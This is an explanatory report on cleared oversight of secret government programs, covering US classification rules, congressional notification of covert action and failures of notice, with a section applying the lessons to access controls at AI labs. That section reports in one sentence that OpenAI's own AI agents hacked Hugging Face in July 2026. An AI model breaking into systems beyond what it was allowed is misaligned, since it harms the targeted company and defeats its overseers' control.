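# Cleared oversight of secret government programs and what it teaches about oversight inside AI labs

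## What is cleared oversight, and why do AI labs raise the question?

Cleared oversight gives a few trusted people access to a secret government program so that they can check it on behalf of those who cannot see it. These people may be legislators, watchdogs employed by the agency, or regulators inside it. They take on the same duties of secrecy as the officials who run the program, and in return they may read its files, question its staff or visit its sites. The United States and the United Kingdom both oversee their intelligence services this way, and the United States also does so for its nuclear weapons sites and the reactors that power its warships. The question of how to oversee secret work has more recently come up for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, because they have begun to close off parts of their work much as governments do.

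Governments need cleared oversight because the rules that keep out spies also keep out the reporters, judges, auditors and voters who would ordinarily notice that an agency was breaking the law or wasting money. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* that classification is meant to make it less likely that a person or a foreign nation will get government information without authorization and use it to harm national security. But a government can't tell its own public about a program and still hide it from a foreign intelligence service that reads the same newspapers.

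President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the main American rules on classification. It bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or agency embarrassment. That ban is hard to enforce by itself, since nobody can tell whether a secret hides a crime without reading the secret. People who already hold the information may challenge its classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but people who don't know a document exists have no way to do so.

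So someone with a right to look has to check secret programs. An overseer is any person or institution entitled to check a secret program, and the overseen body is the agency or company that runs it. The overseer relies on an access right, which is a rule in law or contract that entitles it to access to information, people or premises.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

An American official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods or the weak points of infrastructure. The official must also expect its unauthorized release to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The severity of that damage determines the level, which is Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

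A person must meet three conditions to see any of it. An agency head or a delegate must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also need the particular information for their work, a condition known as "need to know."

A clearance is a judgment about a person's trustworthiness, up to a given level. Need-to-know is a separate decision, made by whoever holds the information, about whether that person needs a particular piece of it for a particular task. According to a government pamphlet on the standard nondisclosure agreement, hosted by the archive site The Black Vault, the holder must confirm the other person's identity, clearance and need-to-know. This rule is sensible among colleagues, but an overseer may have to request a file from the official whose conduct is in question,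 and that official then decides whether the overseer needs it. Much of the value of an access right is that it takes this decision away from the official.

The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know test for historical researchers, for people who once held senior posts by presidential appointment, and for former Presidents and Vice Presidents, but the list does not include overseers. In 1994 Congress told the President to establish the general rules on access, which bind the whole executive branch, instead of writing them itself. That provision appears in the U.S. Code as *Access to Classified Information* (2014). The branch that runs the secret programs therefore also writes most of the rules on who may see them.

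For its most sensitive work, an agency can add a compartment on top of ordinary clearance. A compartment is a closed list of the people who may see one program. Reading someone in means formally adding them to the list, usually after a briefing and another signature. The order's name for this arrangement is a special access program. Unless the President authorizes someone else, only the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, or the principal deputy of any of them may create one. They may do so only if a statute requires it, or if they judge that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal eligibility tests would not protect it. The number of people with access must stay reasonably small.

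The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, checks whether agencies follow the classification rules, including in special access programs. An analyst there can hold a Top Secret clearance and still be kept out of such a program, because the head of the agency that runs it may limit access to the office's director and one other employee, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. The director then has to judge the program without the staff who would normally do the reading.

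### Where an overseer can sit

A legislature is outside the executive, so the head of an intelligence agency cannot dismiss the legislators who make up the intelligence committees of the US Congress and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). Congress can also cut off a program's money. But legislators' distance from the agencies weakens their oversight. They do not work in an agency's buildings or on its computer systems, they depend heavily on briefings that the agency prepares, and they can hardly ask about a program that nobody has told them about.

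An inspector general works inside an agency but is partly independent of it, auditing and investigating its work and reporting to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general know the agency's staff and records, and they hear complaints that would never reach a congressional committee. They can still be shut out of a program held in a compartment, which only people with special clearance can enter. In 2006 Glenn Fine, the inspector general of the Justice Department, was looking into a surveillance program aimed at communications with al Qaeda. His investigators needed special clearances, and The Washington Times (2006) reported, citing a letter from Fine to the House Judiciary Committee, that the White House had agreed to grant them. The White House was also defending the program as lawful, so the investigation depended on the consent of people with a stake in its outcome.

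An internal regulator is part of the chain of command and answers to the same boss as the people it checks. Naval Reactors, which both develops and regulates the US Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, is a long-standing example. The classification rules create the same kind of position. Each agency head appoints a senior official to oversee the agency's handling of secrets, and may also appoint a separate one for special access programs. An internal regulator should have little trouble getting access, because the boss can order people to let it in, but it runs into trouble when it wants to stop something the boss wants done.

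Some institutions fall in between. The Information Security Oversight Office and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites, are part of the executive branch but outside the agencies they check. As a rough rule, an overseer closer to a program sees more of it but has less freedom to object to it. However, a strong right of access can let a distant overseer see much more, and protection from dismissal can make an overseer close to the program considerably more independent.

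### How access fails

An access right depends on the overseen body to honor it, and the failures take five forms.

- Refusal: the overseen body says no. An agency head who thinks that a request from the Information Security Oversight Office poses an exceptional security risk may recommend that the President deny it.
- Delay: the answer comes late. In that same procedure the agency has 60 days to send its written reasons, the provision sets no deadline for the President's reply, and the office gets nothing while it waits.
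- Narrowing: the overseen body tells too few people. The President may inform eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, of the most sensitive covert actions in place of the full intelligence committees.
- Misleading: the overseer hears something false or incomplete. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2014 that the CIA had given it inaccurate testimony about the detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects.
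- Starving: the overseer lacks the staff, money or members to do the job. In January 2025 the White House removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, and left it with one.

Some of these are much easier to notice than others. An overseer that is refused knows what it asked for and can complain to a superior, to the legislature or in public. One that is misled doesn't know there is anything to complain about until the truth comes out some other way, and may meanwhile vouch for the program in good faith. Misleading the overseer is arguably the worst of the five, because the overseen body then gets credit for having been checked.

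Narrowing is harder to judge because it is often lawful, and sometimes reasonable, since every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. But a legislator who is told about a program and has no staff to study it and no colleague to discuss it with can do very little about it, and the overseen body can still claim afterwards that it told the legislature. Starving can happen without any dispute over secrecy, because an overseer may have a legal right to every file but no staff to read them.

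The failures are also connected. An agency that delays its answer to a request until the program has ended has refused the request without having to give reasons. An overseer with too few staff is easier to mislead because it can check less of what it is told against the underlying records.

### Why AI companies keep closed lists

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever copies them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes unreleased weights as a target for everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, who could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, though a company might not detect or announce one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks because one compromised employee could steal years of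 research in minutes. It cites a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that makes reducing the number of people with access to sensitive systems a priority, and suggests that something like government clearances would help AI companies divide up sensitive work. Some companies already divide their work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has developed projects under a system it calls "tenting", in which only staff who have been read into a project may see its code and data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). While the company was building its o1 model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policy told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. OpenAI has since refined the system.

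An access list that keeps out spies can also keep out safety researchers who need the guarded information. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, who said that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outside evaluators need to judge a model's risk. One example is a model's architecture, or internal design. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had warned inside the company that possible new architectures could make its systems harder to understand or control. The company told The Wall Street Journal, for *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this account, and the public evidence does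 not settle who is right. Anthropic, a rival developer, has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, but Anthropic's employees are not to share model architectures with them. METR's staff are in roughly the position of the analyst with a Top Secret clearance, who is trusted in general but not read in. Their access matters more since July 2026, when OpenAI's own AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

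Directors can also be badly placed to supervise a closed project, because they may know only what managers choose to tell them about it. Many large organizations address this with internal audit, a unit that has wide access to company records and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that independent checks at the leading AI developers extend beyond narrow technical matters, such as what a particular model can do, to how the company governs itself or whether it follows its own safety framework. They recommend that companies consider an internal audit unit. They note that auditors who can examine logs, code and infrastructure give a board better assurance than auditors who read only policies and organization charts, but also increase the number of people who could leak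 a secret.

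## What must Congress be told about secret intelligence programs?

American law requires the President to keep the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence "fully and currently informed" about the work of the intelligence agencies. The duty covers nearly everything the agencies do, but the President does not need the committees' permission for any of it. Law and custom give the executive several ways to tell fewer people, and the President or the agency usually decides when to use them.

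### How Congress gained the right to know

Congress received little intelligence before the mid-1970s. Snider's *Sharing Secrets With Lawmakers* attributes the change to the Church and Pike committees, the Senate and House inquiries of 1975–76 into the intelligence agencies. After the investigators documented a pattern of misconduct, the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. According to The Cipher Brief, Senate and CIA staff discussed successive drafts of the resolution creating the Senate committee, and CIA officials worried that annual authorizations might expose the agency's budget.

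The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2013) traces the phrase "fully and currently informed" to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Senate's 1976 resolution repeated it but did not make it binding. Congress wrote it into law for the intelligence committees in 1980. The sponsors explained that agency heads now had to volunteer information as well as answer requests.

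The main exception dates from the same year. President Jimmy Carter had tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the committees beforehand, because he feared a leak. The law then in force, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, required notice of covert operations to as many as eight committees "in a timely fashion", which people generally took to permit notice afterwards. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, was furious and suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress settled on the Gang of Eight, which critics now say is too small a group.

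Congress rewrote the covert action rules in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration used profits from secret arms sales to Iran to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Congress tightened the rules again in 2010.

### The general duty to report

Congress last amended the basic provision in 2010, so the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (2015) gives the current wording. The President must ensure that the committees are told about significant intelligence activities, both current and anticipated. The President must also promptly report any illegal activity and any corrective action taken or planned. But no activity requires the committees' prior approval, a point Senator Howard Baker insisted on in 1980.

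The provision also bars officials from citing the act as authority to withhold information from the committees on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* puts a parallel duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved. They must report significant failures and hand over any material that either committee requests for its work, including the legal basis for an activity. Both requirements apply only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The covert action rules contain the same qualification.

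This wording could exempt the executive branch from much of the duty if read broadly. Senate reports from 1980 and 1991 read it narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1980 report described withholding as something for "extremely rare circumstances", and the 1991 report gave as examples the operational details of military deployments and extraordinarily sensitive diplomatic contacts. At his confirmation as Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper told the Senate that the clause gave him some latitude over how to bring a sensitive matter to the committee, but not over whether to bring it. That reading favors Congress, but a later director could take a different one.

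Agencies also have discretion over what counts as significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) describes a 2017 directive under which each agency decides which of its activities must be reported. The directive's examples include operations that carry a foreseeable risk of exposure and loss of life, new collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, and a pervasive failure of a collection system. Agencies should generally notify Congress within 14 days of their final decision that an activity should be reported, so an agency can take six months to decide and still meet the deadline.

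### A covert action from signature to notice

Covert action has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines it as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the American role. The definition excludes activities meant mainly to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement.

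Suppose the CIA wants to secretly fund an opposition newspaper in another country. It cannot spend anything on the plan until the President has issued a finding, the signed decision that authorizes a covert action. The President must determine that the plan is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, and specify whether the government expects to use outsiders who are not subject to its rules. It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute, and it cannot approve something an agency has already done. In an emergency, the President may approve an operation before there is a written finding, but someone must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

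The President must then report the finding in writing to both committees, as soon as possible and before the operation starts. Each committee's chairman receives a signed copy. Any significant change to the operation, or significant new undertaking under the same finding, requires another written notice. In judging what is significant, the President must consider factors including the danger to life, the cost, and the diplomatic damage if the operation were exposed.

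Under the Gang of Eight procedure, eight members of Congress are notified instead of the full intelligence committees when the President determines that limiting access is "essential" to "meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are the chairman and the senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The President may add other congressional leaders. The lawmakers who negotiated the 1991 act expected presidents to reserve this procedure for operations of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life, and to restrict knowledge just as tightly inside the executive branch. They put those expectations in an explanatory report but not in the statute.

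In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take the decision away from the President altogether and let the committees set the rules for restricted notice. The White House threatened a veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, also from 2013, recounts that the House then accepted the Senate's milder changes, which became law in 2010. They left the President's power in place and attached new duties to it:

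- The President must give reasons for restricting access in writing. The earlier law required a statement of reasons but did not specify that it be written.
- Within 180 days the President must either open the finding to every member of both committees or give the eight a fresh statement of why it has to stay restricted.
- The President must tell the other committee members that a restricted notification exists, and give them a general description of it consistent with the reasons for secrecy.
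- The President must keep a record of which members received the notification and when.

Of these, the notice to other members probably matters most, because a member who knows that a restricted program exists can at least press the chairman about it. The 180-day review is weaker than it looks, because the President can renew the restriction with another statement and the law sets no limit on renewals. The President also decides whether the circumstances are still extraordinary.

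If the President tells nobody in advance, the law still requires the President to "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. The Congressional Research Service reads the provision to mean that this late notice must go to the full committees, so a President who didn't tell the eight beforehand cannot tell only them afterwards.

The statute does not define "timely". When Congress was writing the 1991 act, the executive branch asserted that the Constitution let the President withhold notice for as long as he thought necessary. Congressional negotiators answered that "timely" meant "within a few days". President George H. W. Bush wrote to the House committee's chairman that he expected to give notice within a few days, but that he would rely on his constitutional authority for any longer delay. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the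 CIA, said he would consider resigning if notice was delayed beyond that. Congress conceded that it could not rule out such a constitutional claim by statute, so the time limit depends partly on the President's view of his own constitutional authority.

### The Gang of Four

The two chairmen and their minority counterparts also receive restricted briefings on their own, as the Gang of Four. These usually concern sensitive intelligence collection, which the definition of covert action excludes. The procedure is not in any statute or in either committee's rules. It grew out of informal briefings agencies gave committee leaders before the intelligence committees existed, and committee leaders have generally accepted it. The safeguards Congress attached to the Gang of Eight procedure, such as the 180-day review, do not apply.

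Before his confirmation as CIA director, Leon Panetta defended the practice of briefing only the committees' leaders in cases where disclosure would put lives at risk. He told the Senate in written answers that he would try to agree with those leaders on when to brief everyone else. Some critics argue that the practice is unlawful because the statute requires informing the committees, not just four of their members. Representative Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made a similar argument in 2006 about the limited briefings on the warrantless surveillance program. *Key Dem*, a CBS News report, includes the White House's response that it had briefed Congress appropriately. The textual argument is strong, but the committees have weakened their position by accepting the practice for so long.

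### Secret programs at the Pentagon

Because the definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, the Defense Department can run operations that look much like covert action without a finding. It reports these operations mainly to the armed services and appropriations committees, often afterward. For example, it must notify those committees in writing within 48 hours of a raid to kill or capture a particular person. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2009 House report criticized the Pentagon for describing clandestine intelligence gathering as preparation for military operations that were distant or merely theoretical, and said this work often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees. In 2018 Congress widened the definition of traditional military activities to include clandestine military operations in cyberspace, partly to exempt them from the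 stricter reporting rules for covert action.

The Pentagon's compartments, called special access programs, have their own reporting law. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the Secretary of Defense to send the defense committees a yearly report describing each program, its milestones and its past and expected costs. The Secretary must also justify each new program in a separate report. No program may begin until 30 days after the committees receive notice, which gives them time to object before the department has spent much money.

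The Secretary may leave information out of these reports if including it would harm national security. Programs whose information is withheld this way are called waived special access programs. The Secretary must decide case by case, and must give the missing information and the justification to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee. The law counts the two appropriations subcommittees on defense as defense committees, so at most twelve legislators are entitled to the information. The intelligence committees are not included, although some of their members also sit on the defense committees.

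This waiver covers the contents of the reports but not the 30-day wait. The agency that manages the nuclear weapons program has a parallel rule, available on GovInfo, that lets its administrator waive the wait as well.

In December 2021, Congress barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from taking any action that would limit the defense committees' access to classified programs, including special access programs. The ban is in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, which is named after another Pentagon system of closed lists. It protects the access the committees already had and extends to new programs within their jurisdiction. Congress left the waivers in force, though, and the text does not settle what happens when a waiver conflicts with the ban.

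### What happens in a restricted briefing

If the President treats the newspaper plan as exceptionally sensitive, eight legislators will be briefed on it, and they may not be allowed to bring anyone with them. Harman complained in her 2006 letter to President George W. Bush that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the issues with their committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, who later chaired the House committee, reportedly said that under the same administration he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings, and that his committee therefore could not conduct oversight.

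Cumming (2010) wrote in *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* that the committees' staff directors attended those briefings "at times, but not always". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes restricted notifications as briefings without any written record or note-taking. However, the 2017 directive requires agencies to follow an oral notification with a written one, and the covert action law gives each intelligence committee's chairman a signed copy of the finding, which records what the President approved. A member who wants to check the agency's account of it may still have to rely on memory.

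Most of these restrictions have little basis in law. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute restricts whether or how the four committee leaders share what they learn with the rest of their committees, and apparently none governs whether cleared staff may see it. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* points out that the committees might therefore share the information more widely without any change in the law. Each chamber must have procedures to protect classified information, so members cannot tell whomever they like, but telling a colleague on the same intelligence committee is different from telling a reporter.

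The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight members to decide when the full committees should hear about an operation, and they expected the committees to write procedures for this. The committees' rules do not appear to contain any, and legislators have said that any procedures that exist came about because the executive branch insisted on them. A member who ignored them would probably worry that the agency would share less next time.

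### What a briefed member can do

Critics of restricted notice argue that a briefed member can object to a program but can do little against it. The law gives neither Congress nor the eight a veto. A member who hears a legal justification without a lawyer present may not be able to judge it, and a member who cannot talk to colleagues cannot find out whether anyone shares their doubts. Senator Jay Rockefeller said in 2005 that his briefings on the surveillance program had not given him a chance to approve or disapprove of it.

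Peter Hoekstra, who led the House committee's Republicans, disagreed. He called it "nuts" for members to claim that they could do nothing, and said that he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. Members can raise concerns with the President in person or by letter, and an administration has reason to hesitate when congressional leaders object, because they will remember their warning if things go wrong. But this works only if the President is willing to listen. Hoekstra was complaining to a President of his own party, and outsiders can't check what changed or why.

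Congress has firmer power through its control of money. An intelligence agency may not spend funds on an activity if Congress has denied funding for it. But a covert action usually starts with money Congress has already appropriated to the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies. The agency has to give notice before drawing on the reserve but does not need approval. Congress can refuse to refill it, but usually not until the following year, when the newspaper may already have been printing for months. The eight would also have to persuade other members to cut off the money, and the Congressional Research Service points out that this assumes they tell the committees about the operation.

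The budget argument therefore depends on whether the leaders can inform their full committees. The law appears to allow it, and there is some precedent from the informal practice of the 1970s. Bayh recalled that he and Barry Goldwater, his Republican vice chairman, kept some restricted matters to themselves and decided to tell the entire committee about others. For the statutory Gang of Eight, the Congressional Research Service still listed it as an open question in 2013 whether the leaders had ever decided to inform the committees, and whether presidents had given the explanations the law requires.

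## How often has notice to Congress been withheld or emptied of content?

Presidents and intelligence agencies have repeatedly kept activities from Congress that they were legally required to report, but nobody can say how often. In 2010 the House Intelligence Committee finished an inquiry into sixteen occasions when agencies had not given Congress complete, timely and accurate information, and it classified the report. Three cases are public in enough detail to follow from start to finish: the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran, and a CIA counterterrorism program that the agency disclosed in 2009.

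### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

In early 1984 the CIA mined three Nicaraguan ports as part of its campaign against the country's left-wing Sandinista government. The mines damaged nine vessels, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). The intelligence committees already knew about the campaign. In 1983 the Senate committee had refused to approve more money until the administration set out its aims in a new finding. Officials revised a draft to meet the senators' concerns and presented the signed version that September. Congress then capped spending on the campaign at $24 million for the year.

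The law required advance notice of any "significant anticipated intelligence activity". The CIA told the House committee about the mining on January 31 but did not tell the Senate committee until March 8. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the Senate committee's vice chairman, described that notice as one "singularly obscure" sentence in a two-hour meeting, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1984). CIA officials more or less repeated the sentence on March 13. The committee's staff director said the senators had heard in 1983 that the Contras, rebels backed by the CIA, were training to lay mines, and had assumed that the Contras were doing the mining. On April 5 the Senate voted to give the program another $21 million. On April 10, when the CIA had largely finished the mining, Director of Central Intelligence William Casey gave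 the committee his first formal account of it.

The notice to the Senate was late and, more seriously, so incomplete that it misled the committee. A senator would have had to catch one sentence and already know what to ask about it. The CIA later cited that sentence as proof that it had reported the operation. In a bulletin to its staff on April 12, the agency claimed that it had complied with both the letter and the spirit of the law.

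Barry Goldwater, the committee's Republican chairman, had spent days on the Senate floor debating money for a program whose details he did not know. Goldwater (1984) wrote Casey a furious letter, noting that the CIA had apparently briefed the House. Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman. On April 26 Casey apologized and accepted the committee's conclusion that he had not adequately informed it in time, and Moynihan withdrew his resignation. Senator Jake Garn, a committee member, disagreed that Casey had failed to notify the committee.

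Casey signed an agreement with the committee on June 6, 1984, with President Ronald Reagan's approval. The mining had shown that an agency could treat a dramatic new operation as a routine part of a program the committee already knew about. In response, the agreement required separate advance notice of such an operation if it was politically sensitive, could have serious consequences, involved American personnel or needed the President's approval. The committee would also get specified written material with each new finding and a full annual briefing on all covert actions.

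Within months of the agreement, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence warned that delays could push notice past the start of an operation, and Casey agreed to fixed time limits. Congress used its control of money effectively, but only after the mines had done their damage. In October it suspended funding for the paramilitary campaign until the end of February 1985 and required a new vote of both houses to resume it. The committee wrote that poor supervision and management of the program had certainly contributed to that outcome.

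### The Iran arms sales

The June agreement worked only if Casey was willing to report and the President was willing to let him. Nineteen months after approving it, Reagan signed a finding that ordered Casey to "refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until the President directed otherwise. The finding, printed in full in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987), authorized the government to help intermediaries supply arms to supposed moderates in Iran. Its stated aims were to establish a more moderate Iranian government, obtain intelligence, and secure the release of American hostages in Beirut.

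A CIA staff lawyer's first draft of the finding contained the standard instruction to report to the intelligence committees. On January 3, 1986, Stanley Sporkin, the agency's general counsel, put that passage in brackets and wrote the opposite instruction above it. Reagan signed the finding on January 17.

Reagan skipped advance notice under a provision that the Los Angeles Times' *Bypassed Congressional Oversight* (1986) called controversial. He still owed the committees timely notice afterwards, but his order set no date for it, so what was formally a delay amounted in practice to a refusal. The committees heard nothing for more than nine months, until a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales on November 3, 1986, as the Levin Center recounts. The concealment lasted about a year in all, because the CIA had assisted with a shipment in November 1985, before anyone had put a finding in writing.

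Officials then misled the committees as well. Casey testified to the Senate committee later that month from a statement that most of the key participants had helped write. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*, the committee's staff found that he had not disclosed the unusual after-the-fact procedure for getting the President's approval, or that the CIA had excluded key Cabinet members when preparing it. An independent counsel later concluded that several administration officials had systematically and willfully withheld large volumes of relevant documents from investigators, according to the university web page *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*, which reproduces his conclusions.

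Republicans who dissented from the congressional investigation's report attributed the affair to errors of judgment and pointed out that Reagan had since changed his procedures for notifying Congress, but Congress wanted a change in the law. Conner's *Intelligence Oversight* describes the 1991 act as the first significant reform of intelligence oversight in more than a decade. The act gave covert action its first statutory definition and required findings to be in writing. Its ban on retroactive approval of operations would have ruled out what happened in November 1985. But it left "timely" undefined, so a President could still try what Reagan did in January 1986.

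### The program disclosed in 2009

On June 23, 2009, CIA Director Leon Panetta learned of a counterterrorism program that his agency had kept from Congress for about eight years. He ended it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day, according to CBS News' *Cheney Linked to Concealing CIA Project*. People familiar with his account said Vice President Dick Cheney had directed the CIA to keep the program from Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program*.

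Accounts differ on what the program was. Roll Call's *Reyes to Launch Full Investigation Into CIA Program* (2009) described it as a plan to assassinate terrorist leaders. Officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Officials say Cheney told CIA not to discuss program* called it an intelligence-gathering effort. The difference matters because a secret plan to kill people abroad would probably fall under the stricter rules for covert action, while the CIA had to report an intelligence-gathering effort only if it was significant. The same officials said later CIA directors had not told Congress because the program never developed far enough to merit a briefing.

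Dennis Blair, then the Director of National Intelligence, told The Washington Post that the CIA's decision not to report to Congress was "a judgment call", though he thought the agency should have reported. The page carrying emptywheel's blog post *CIA Secretly Breaking the Law with Impunity Again* reproduces his remarks. Representative Jan Schakowsky, who led the House inquiry that followed, told CBS News that the omission was deliberate and that several CIA directors had decided not to tell Congress.

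The executive branch's own guidance weakens the officials' defense. At a hearing recorded in the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Congressional Notification* (2009), Robert Litt, the chief lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, agreed that if the Vice President directed or approved an activity, that was evidence that it was significant. He said a 2006 policy memorandum specified this. If Cheney was directing how the CIA handled the program, it would have been hard to treat as minor, at least from 2006 onward. Representative Anna Eshoo added that the law does not make reporting depend on whether an activity has become operational.

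If the accounts of Cheney's order are correct, this was a refusal, although the committees never asked because they did not know there was anything to ask about. It may also be that each new director honestly believed too little had happened to report. In that case, the vagueness of the word "significant" was much of the reason Congress was not told.

### Iran and Venezuela in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent disputes concern open military force, which falls under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. It requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to end the operation after 60 days unless Congress authorizes it. The Gang of Eight procedure is part of covert action law, which does not cover an air strike that the President announces the same day.

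Officials also use the Gang of Eight to give notice of open strikes. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had briefed the group on February 24. Before the attack, he called all eight leaders and reached seven, according to a White House statement in Mint's *What is the Gang of Eight?*. This was much better notice than the committees received in 1986, but most of Congress heard nothing. Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*, citing the Harvard Kennedy School, notes that notifying the eight is not congressional approval. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, accused the President of "acts of war unauthorized by Congress".

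The argument then moved to the 60-day limit. In June several inspectors general began a legally required review of the war and acknowledged that it had run past 60 days, while the administration maintained that hostilities were over (Gardenswartz and Bull, *Government watchdogs to review Iran war*, 2026). On July 13 President Donald Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted the week before (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). Lawmakers were already debating resolutions to halt the war (Roll Call, *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran*, 2026). None of the five access failures describes this part of the dispute well, because Congress knew about the war and was arguing over whether the President could continue it.

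Both laws were relevant in the case of Venezuela. Trump said publicly in October 2025 that he had authorized CIA operations there, and any covert action among them was subject to the rules on findings and notice. The military's strikes on suspected drug boats, which began in September 2025, were open attacks and raised war powers questions instead. Mint reports that the eight received a briefing on January 5, 2026, after American forces had captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A legislator who wanted a say beforehand would consider that late, but the timing would have broken covert action law only if the capture counted as a covert action rather than a traditional military or law enforcement operation.

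### Why nobody can calculate a rate

The House inquiry comes closest to a systematic count. The committee reviewed thousands of pages from all sixteen parts of the intelligence community and interviewed more than 35 people. Its sixteen instances spanned three administrations, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010). Silvestre Reyes, the chairman, could say publicly only that in several of these instances certain individuals had not met the agencies' own standards. The investigation also covered the program Panetta disclosed, the destruction of CIA interrogation videotapes, and the CIA's part in the downing of a missionary plane in Peru.

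In 2001 the Peruvian air force shot down a plane during an anti-drug program that the CIA supported, killing two Americans, Veronica and Charity Bowers. At the 2009 hearing Representative Jeff Miller, a Republican, said the CIA's inspector general had described at length how certain officers deliberately misled the committees about the case. Miller said he was "stunned by the ease" with which they had kept the information from Congress.

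The sixteen instances are not a full count of the times notice failed, because the committee chose which instances to examine and the total depends on how serious a lapse has to be to count. In a 2010 interview on the emptywheel blog, Speaker Nancy Pelosi said the same inquiry had found five major incidents that the CIA failed to report. In 2007, the House committee had disclosed that agencies failed to report a significant covert action. The agencies called the lapse inadvertent, but the committee called it a violation of the law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains*. That case may or may not be one of the sixteen.

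Miller called the inquiry vague and ill-conceived and complained that Democrats had barely consulted Republicans. CBS News reported that other Republicans said calls for an investigation were meant to give political cover to Pelosi, who had accused the CIA of lying to her. These criticisms are a good reason to be careful about how the committee picked its cases, but they give less reason to doubt that the failures happened. Miller's own complaint about Peru was as harsh as anything the Democrats said.

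Calculating a rate also requires the number of activities that agencies should have reported. That number is secret, and even people with full access would disagree about it because they have different views of what is significant. Litt told the House that agencies had provided information to the committees on "literally hundreds" of occasions since the start of that Congress in January 2009. This suggests that routine reporting was common, but his figure includes ordinary briefings and hearings. It also covers only ten months, while the sixteen failures occurred under three administrations, so dividing the failures by his figure would not give a meaningful rate.

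The count of failures is also incomplete, because it leaves out concealments that were never discovered. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 1,000 reportable activities and sixteen known failures, for an apparent rate of 1.6 percent. If only one failure in ten came to light, the true rate would be 16 percent. Nothing in the public record shows which of the two rates would be closer to the truth.

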